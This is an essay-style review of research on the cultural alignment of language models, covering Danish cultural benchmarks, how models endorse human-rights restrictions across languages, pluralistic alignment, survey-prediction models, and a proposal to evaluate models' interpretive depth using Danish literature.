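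A local model could still be worth having if it served its own public better than a stronger foreign one. Denmark has a clear case for trying to build one. Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *Daisy*, used Google's model Gemma 3 to generate 741 questions from Wikipedia pages about works in the Danish Culture Canon, a 2006 official selection of the country's heritage. A native Danish speaker then approved or corrected each question and its answer. The researchers tested five open models from American and French companies, scoring each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. The best, Llama 3.3, scored 0.27 out of 1. Gemma 3, which handles Danish comparatively well, scored only 0.19 without the Wikipedia pages and attributed one poem to Holger Danske, a legendary hero.

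The answers are on Danish Wikipedia, so they were very probably in the models' training data. Including local facts in the training data is therefore not enough to ensure that a model can reproduce them. However, the benchmark doesn't cover everyday culture or test knowledge of Danish values, and many Danes might fail its questions about the dimensions of artworks. Nielsen and colleagues also didn't test a Danish-trained model in this paper.

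More direct evidence comes from *DaKultur* (Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2025), in which 63 Danish participants wrote their own questions and accepted or rejected the answers of three models. Over 1,038 exchanges, training on text by native speakers more than doubled the acceptance rate, while training on automatically translated data was not enough. Nielsen and colleagues object that some of the questions, such as what Danes order at a café, invite stereotypes. But the participants judged whether an answer was any good to them, which matters more to users than a model's recall of a canon.

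This supports Hershcovich's views on local data more than his views on independence. Danish researchers made SnakModel, for example, by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Danish text. This is a cheap way to improve a model's Danish, but it depends on an American company publishing the original model, and the new model may keep some of the original's values.

### Human rights as a common floor

Adaptation may be undesirable when an answer concerns someone's basic rights. Samway, Takagi and colleagues, including Hershcovich, examined such answers in eight languages in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026). They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, covering 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, two levels of severity, and three situations: ordinary times, civil unrest and a natural disaster.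 They then used Google Translate to translate the scenarios into the other seven languages, for a total of 1,152.

Eleven models responded in their own words, and GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 (strongly rejecting the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorsing it). Most models endorsed restrictions significantly more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The paper's summary describes Romanian as close to English, but the detailed results show slightly higher endorsement in Romanian, as in Arabic, Russian and Zulu. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, varied the most, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

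The study did not survey Chinese and Hindi speakers, so it cannot show that such differences bring the models closer to their views. Someone who favours adaptation might welcome the differences if those speakers did give governments more latitude. The scenarios also don't name a country, so a Chinese speaker in Taiwan or Singapore would get the same answer as one in Beijing, which repeats the mistake of treating a language as a culture.

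GPT-3.5's result in Hindi is especially hard to defend as adaptation. Half of the scenarios describe severe restrictions, so even if the model gave every mild one the maximum of 5, it must have averaged at least 4.2 on the severe ones. The model is more likely to have been poor at weighing the scenarios in Hindi than to have learned what Hindi speakers think. Machine translation may also have made some restrictions sound milder, although Samway and colleagues found that the scenarios kept much of their meaning when translated back into English.

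Samway and colleagues say the variation raises concerns about equitable treatment, and they recommend human oversight where models assist with legal or administrative decisions. They also recognise that interpretations of human rights differ between cultures, and want future studies to use other frameworks, such as the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Their position is firmer than that of the 2022 paper, which called preserving a culture while changing it an "impossible position", but they don't claim that the Universal Declaration settles every conflict.

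A model can also apply a common standard in a biased way. All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on political and civil rights, such as a fair trial. The United States has ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights but not the one on economic, social and cultural rights, while China has done the reverse. A model could thus favour one side of an old political dispute while appearing to defend human rights in general.

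Prompts had an even larger effect than language. Samway and colleagues told the models to act as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average rating differed by 3.10 points between the two instructions, on a scale with a range of four points. When told to defend authority, Gemma 3 came close to endorsing everything, while Claude Sonnet 4's rating stayed at 2.4. A common floor meant to protect people from their own government has to hold even when an official adds such an instruction to the prompt.

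### Pluralistic alignment and disagreement within countries

Researchers in pluralistic alignment, which aims to have models represent or serve several sets of values instead of one, often want models to follow such instructions. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims and illustrate them with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. Under *Overton pluralism*, a model sets out the range of views people hold. Under *steerable pluralism*, it answers from a given perspective, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first. Under *distributional pluralism*, it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. Models trained to predict survey results are also meant to do this.

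Cultural prompting is a form of steerable pluralism in which the perspective is a country's. The human rights study shows a drawback of steerability that did not matter in the wine and recipe studies, since nobody loses a right when a model follows an instruction to write for Chinese wine drinkers. Steerability and the protection of rights are compatible if developers let users and communities steer a model on most matters but not on a short list of protections, which someone would still have to write.

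Wu and Bodhwani also ask whose preferences define success, much as Hershcovich did in 2023. They warn that a model can reproduce a country's dominant norm and overlook disagreement within the country. Even a perfect match with national opinion can hide errors about groups within the country. Suppose a country consists of two groups of equal size, and 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other favour a policy. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts that half the country is in favour.

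In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement of this kind. They showed everyday chatbot requests, each with several possible replies, to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The replies leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. For example, a chatbot might suggest that someone struggling with a loss turn to their faith for support, or it might say that healing takes time.

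In all five countries, people's preferences centred on balanced replies, but a substantial share of people favoured each combination of values. A chatbot adapted to the average Brazilian would therefore disappoint many Brazilians, and it couldn't infer from a user's country alone whether someone grieving is devout.

The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied much less than people did. Their replies in English almost always leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and covered only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. They leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and security-minded replies.

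This uniformity also makes models harder to correct. Developers usually learn what people want by asking them to choose among a model's replies, so people can't choose a traditional reply if the model doesn't offer one. When the researchers drew four replies in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15 per cent of the time. When they asked a model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 per cent, which shows that the models could already express other values but rarely did so by default. Models tuned on these more varied replies learned all the value preferences better.

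Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, for which people in the same five countries made 233,319 choices between replies. Many participants judged several conversations, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies. Developers can use the data to study an individual's preferences and disagreements over the same replies, both of which a national average would hide. They cannot use it to determine which reply to give a grieving user who has not mentioned religion.

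## 2025 to 2026: From value surveys to open answers and interpretation

Hershcovich kept using value surveys after the 2023 study of ChatGPT, despite its weak statistics. In 2025 he helped train models to predict how answers are distributed across a whole population, instead of asking them about its average person. By 2026 he was also arguing that a model's agreement with a survey does not show whether it can interpret a culture.

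### Predicting a country's answers

Surveys are slow and expensive, so social scientists would benefit from a model that could predict the results. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models to do this with the World Values Survey. Hershcovich is the last of its six authors. In one example, Andorrans were asked how interested they were in politics, and each of the four answers drew between 15 and 29 per cent of respondents. A model that predicted only the most popular answer would not show how divided they were.

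Cao and colleagues give the model a country, a question and a list of lettered answers. They read off its scores for A, B, C and D as the next word and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1. They then measure how far these probabilities are from the human shares, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

gap = sum over the answers of: human share × ln(human share ÷ model's probability)

The gap is zero when the two sets of figures are identical. In this example the human shares are real and the model's are invented:

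| Answer | People in Andorra | Model before training | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very interested | 15.2% | 10% | 15% |
| Somewhat interested | 29.0% | 50% | 30% |
| Not very interested | 28.3% | 30% | 30% |
| Not at all interested | 27.5% | 10% | 25% |

The gap falls from 0.17 to 0.002. Training makes small adjustments to the model that shrink the gap across 6,841 combinations of question and country.

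Cao and colleagues trained the models on 46 countries and tested them on others, including eight in Africa. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Training raised the average score of one Llama 3 model from 0.61 to 0.82. The model scored almost 0.9 on questions it had trained on when the countries were new, but only about 0.78 on new questions. On a different survey, by the Pew Research Center, its score rose from about 0.62 to 0.76. Even after training, it identified a country's most popular answer only 56 to 57 per cent of the time.

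Cao and colleagues also replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, and the trained Llama model still scored 0.79. Most of its improvement therefore came from learning how people tend to answer such questions in any country, and giving it the right country added only about 0.04. The models' predictions also varied less between countries than real answers do. Cao and colleagues advise against using such models in place of surveys for now.

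*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) has the same goal and applies much the same training method to groups within a population. Haijiang Liu, Hershcovich and others took a different approach in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). Their system, MARK, infers a person's likely personality type from demographic details before predicting their answers to the World Values Survey. It was 10 per cent more accurate than earlier methods.

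### Surveys as tests of a model's values

Researchers can check a model's prediction of a survey result against the real result. It is harder to tell what a model's own survey answers reveal about the model, partly because they depend on how the question is formatted. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change in format could therefore make a model seem to move from one country's views to another's.

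The answer options offered to a model also affect its apparent values. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues reproduced unequal preferences among 11 countries using a four-point scale that forced the model to favour one side. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. A forced choice may reveal a slight leaning that a neutral option hides, but it can also make that leaning look like a firm preference.

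Fixed options also leave out what a model would say in its own words. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, told GPT-4o to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India to 72 questions with two possible answers. When it had to pick one, fewer than 2 per cent of its responses were unusable. When it wrote an editorial, social media post or similar text on the same question, 29 to 40 per cent of the texts fitted neither answer. The rest matched human opinion about as well as the direct choices did, or slightly better. Forcing a choice therefore hid many mixed or evasive responses, but there is little sign that it distorted the model's overall leaning. On human rights, ratings and free-text answers differed noticeably.

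National averages are another weakness, as the Andorran figures show. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected values and judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their estimate of a community's values shifted when they included only some of its subgroups. Models that simulated the community varied less than its members did and resembled some subgroups more than others.

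Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, warn that translating a question, or the labels on its rating scale, can change what the question measures. They cite cross-cultural psychology research on the errors this causes when comparing people. The survey-prediction study cannot establish whether translation causes similar errors when testing models. Its Llama model did almost as well in Chinese as in English, which shows that the model could handle both versions but not that respondents understood them in the same way.

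Finally, a model can match people's answers without understanding them. The survey-prediction models, for example, are trained only to predict the right percentages, so they never have to give reasons. In *CRaFT*, Hossain and Afli therefore scored models' explanations as well as their answers on 50 questions from the World Values Survey. Yao and colleagues found a similar problem with people's questionnaire answers, which were a weak guide to the values participants put first in a concrete situation. Participants could also give similar answers despite having different priorities.

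Surveys still have advantages that are hard to replace. The wave of the World Values Survey that Cao and colleagues used covers more than 80,000 people in 66 countries, and researchers know how the organisers chose them. Nobody can say as precisely whose views a collection of web pages represents. Hershcovich and his 2026 co-authors accept that surveys can show whether a model systematically favours certain responses. Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make such tests "fundamentally invalid", and recommend that researchers register their methods in advance. Researchers can also repeat a survey with the options reordered, the wording changed and a neutral answer added. If the model still leans the same way, the format is unlikely to be the reason.

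### The case for open answers

Open-ended evaluation judges a model by its free text instead of its choice among fixed options. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues for it in social simulation, where language models play members of the public. Hershcovich is again the last author, and the paper appeared at the EACL conference in 2026. Of the 53 simulation studies Ma and colleagues checked, only 11 included any open text and only four relied mainly on it.

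Their argument draws on decades of research on human surveys. Open questions let people raise concerns that the researcher did not expect, and steer them less towards the researcher's categories. The answers also show how people understood the question. Ma and colleagues expect similar benefits with models. For example, a model playing a conservative who is sceptical about climate change might mention economic priorities. Researchers could then check whether this reasoning suits the character, which they could not do if the model only answered "disagree".

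A person's explanation is some evidence of why they hold a view, but a model's may have little to do with how it reached its answer, as Hershcovich and his co-authors acknowledged in 2026. Ma and colleagues report no experiments. They say that most evidence of Western bias comes from closed questions, and that nobody yet knows whether open answers would increase the bias, reduce it or change its form.

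Free text is also much harder to score. Social scientists usually write a set of categories, have at least two people sort the answers, and resolve disagreements. A model can do some of this work. Bravansky and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort their texts, and it was right in 98 per cent of the cases they checked by hand. But Ma and colleagues warn that the choice of categories can shape the result, which is another way researchers' expectations can influence their findings.

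It is also unclear what counts as a good answer. Standard measures of overlap with a reference text do not work when many answers are acceptable. Ma and colleagues suggest checking whether the answers are coherent, vary as much as people's do, and match what real people say. The last check needs a large collection of people's free-text answers from many cultures, and existing surveys contain few.

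### How far the field has moved

Scoring is difficult even when the answer is only a few words long. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) ran *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, a competition on knowledge of everyday life, such as when people in a region usually have dinner. It covered 33 language-culture pairs, and 62 teams completed it. The organisers also tested GPT-4.1 for comparison. On questions about Ireland, it scored 91 per cent when choosing among four options, 60 per cent when writing short answers in English, and 41 per cent when writing them in Irish.

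Guessing explains part of the difference, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time. Scoring also contributes, because Ousidhoum and colleagues accepted only answers that matched one given by native speakers. They did this because a similar answer can still be wrong (having cake for breakfast is not the same as having a croissant). One team had people check its Persian answers, and their ratings were 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer's. More teams entered the multiple-choice part of the competition.

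The competition tests knowledge rather than values. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, stayed closer to the older surveys. They replaced the questionnaire with 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and had models argue both sides before agreeing or disagreeing. They converted the answers into scores on the six Hofstede dimensions. They report that American and Chinese models follow the pattern of people in their respective countries. However, they compared only two models from each country, and they compared the models with people using only statements that had divided the two groups, which exaggerates the contrast.

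Yao and colleagues moved further from surveys, though they also collected over 1,400 questionnaires. They had people choose situations that mattered in their own culture, state which values should come first and write a response, for more than 6,000 questions. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2025) also replaced abstract questions with realistic situations. Researchers are adding open answers and concrete situations to surveys more than they are abandoning surveys, and most still divide people by country.

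### Why culture is not a list of facts

Zhou and colleagues made a more basic objection in *Culture is Not Trivia*. Some researchers search the web for statements of the form "in this group, people believe this" and treat them as cultural knowledge. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a collection mainly records stereotypes, because it shows what the writers think about a group, and that it omits whatever people take for granted and never discuss. A stereotype can also outlast the facts behind it. Pittsburgh's reputation for being unpretentious goes back to its industrial working class, but many of its residents now work in health care or higher education.

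Even a true fact about a group may not explain what one of its members means. Zhou and colleagues describe a study of Asian American high school students who sometimes spoke in the style of a foreigner. This could be accommodation when they were talking with immigrant parents, but mockery when they were among classmates. A model that has learned only that some Asian Americans speak this way cannot distinguish the two.

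For practical systems, Zhou and colleagues recommend localisation, in which developers start from a particular application and its users. For a health chatbot, users' understanding of medical language may matter more than their nationality. This approach would be less helpful for a general assistant, whose users may ask about anything.

### Interpretive depth

*From annotation to reasoning*, released in September 2026, develops the point about context into a proposal for testing models. Hershcovich wrote the first draft, and his co-authors are literary scholars at the University of Copenhagen. They used ChatGPT to help draft and revise it. Hershcovich and colleagues use "interpretive depth" to mean how well a model explains an expression in context, supports its reading with evidence, weighs plausible alternatives and answers criticism. They present it as a complement to breadth, the range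 of languages, communities and knowledge that a test covers. A model might know proverbs from 50 countries and still miss that a speaker is using one ironically.

They propose starting with literature, where scholars often prefer different readings of a text but can agree that both are well supported. Writers also constantly borrow and alter earlier expressions. Their main example comes from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", in which the elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey. The narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem", the heavenly city of gold and precious stones in the Book of Revelation, and then describes ordinary streets.

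The image of heaven can be read as pointing to Madam Bæk's failing health and approaching death. It can also be read as gentle comedy, because she would inspect heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen. Both readings can be right at once. A model has to explain what the comparison does in the story as well as find its biblical source.

Hershcovich and colleagues outline four kinds of task. Applied to Blixen's story, they might look like this:

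| Task | Question for the model | What experts would check |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a reference | Which earlier text does "new Jerusalem" recall? | Whether the model names a source and justifies the link |
| Interpret its use | What does the comparison add to the portrait of Madam Bæk? | Whether it considers the narrator, the story and the period |
| Compare readings | What supports the reading about death, and what supports the comic one? | Whether the evidence is accurate and both readings get a fair account |
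| Revise after criticism | What changes if a scholar disputes some of the evidence? | Whether the revision deals with that problem |

In the last task, a model should also keep a sound reading when the critic gives no good reason to change it. ChatGPT might have failed such a test in 2023, when it changed its answer about the average Chinese person after hearing about one friend. Hershcovich and colleagues would include less familiar works so that models rely less on memorised commentary.

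They want experts to judge three things separately about each answer. The first is whether it contains *errors*, such as a claim that Blixen's narrator describes streets of gold in Copenhagen. The second is its *support*, meaning how well it connects accurate evidence to its reading and deals with alternatives. The third is how *plausible* its reading is. A scholar could give the comic reading high marks for support but still find the reading about death more plausible.

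When readings exclude one another, an expert could divide 100 per cent probability among them. The two readings of Madam Bæk's arrival can coexist, so each would get its own grade. The researchers would keep every expert's judgement and reasons instead of taking a majority vote. This extends the 2022 paper's advice to publish all annotators' judgements, and adds that a rare view can be better argued than a common one.

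The proposal is part of CuRe (Cultural Reasoning for Responsible Language Model Development), which the Independent Research Fund Denmark is funding from 2026 to 2030. Its researchers plan to build tests from Danish literature, student essays and expert commentary, and to adapt Danish language models using feedback from experts. The work is at an early stage. jobRxiv's advertisement for a post on the project, *PhD fellowship in natural language processing*, gives February 2027 as the expected starting date.

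### Problems with the proposal

Hershcovich and colleagues report no experiment, so they have not shown that scholars can judge support consistently while disagreeing about plausibility. They say this needs testing. If scholars tend to find the readings they prefer better supported, the two judgements would not be separate. A trial with a few dozen answers and several scholars could give early evidence on whether this happens.

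Cost is another obstacle. A computer can score thousands of multiple-choice answers in seconds, but here several specialists would have to read each answer and explain their marks. Hershcovich and colleagues admit that detailed feedback is expensive and propose testing whether it improves models enough to justify the cost. Automated judges would be cheaper, but the authors want researchers to check them against human experts first. They don't estimate how many experts a test would need, which matters if other countries are to copy it.

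The experts may also share biases. Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that the conventions of scholarly communities can exclude voices and make assumptions seem natural, and that canon formation affects which texts survive for study. They propose documenting who the experts are and letting others challenge both the criteria and the models. That makes a bias easier to spot but does not bring in the people whom the conventions exclude. The 2022 paper had recommended working with members of the culture in question, but literature professors are a small and unusual group of Danes.

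Skill with literature may not carry over to everyday advice either. The authors say that each new field needs its own criteria and tests. They give the example of law, citing a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases in which more comprehensive analysis did not make models' predictions of the outcome more accurate.

In their paper, they say least about what a model should do when values conflict. The careers chatbot, for example, might accurately explain why many people think scarce jobs should go to men first and why others disagree, and experts might give both explanations full marks. But while a model can present two readings of Blixen together, the chatbot would still have to advise the woman asking about a job, and it cannot advise her both to apply and to leave the job to a man.
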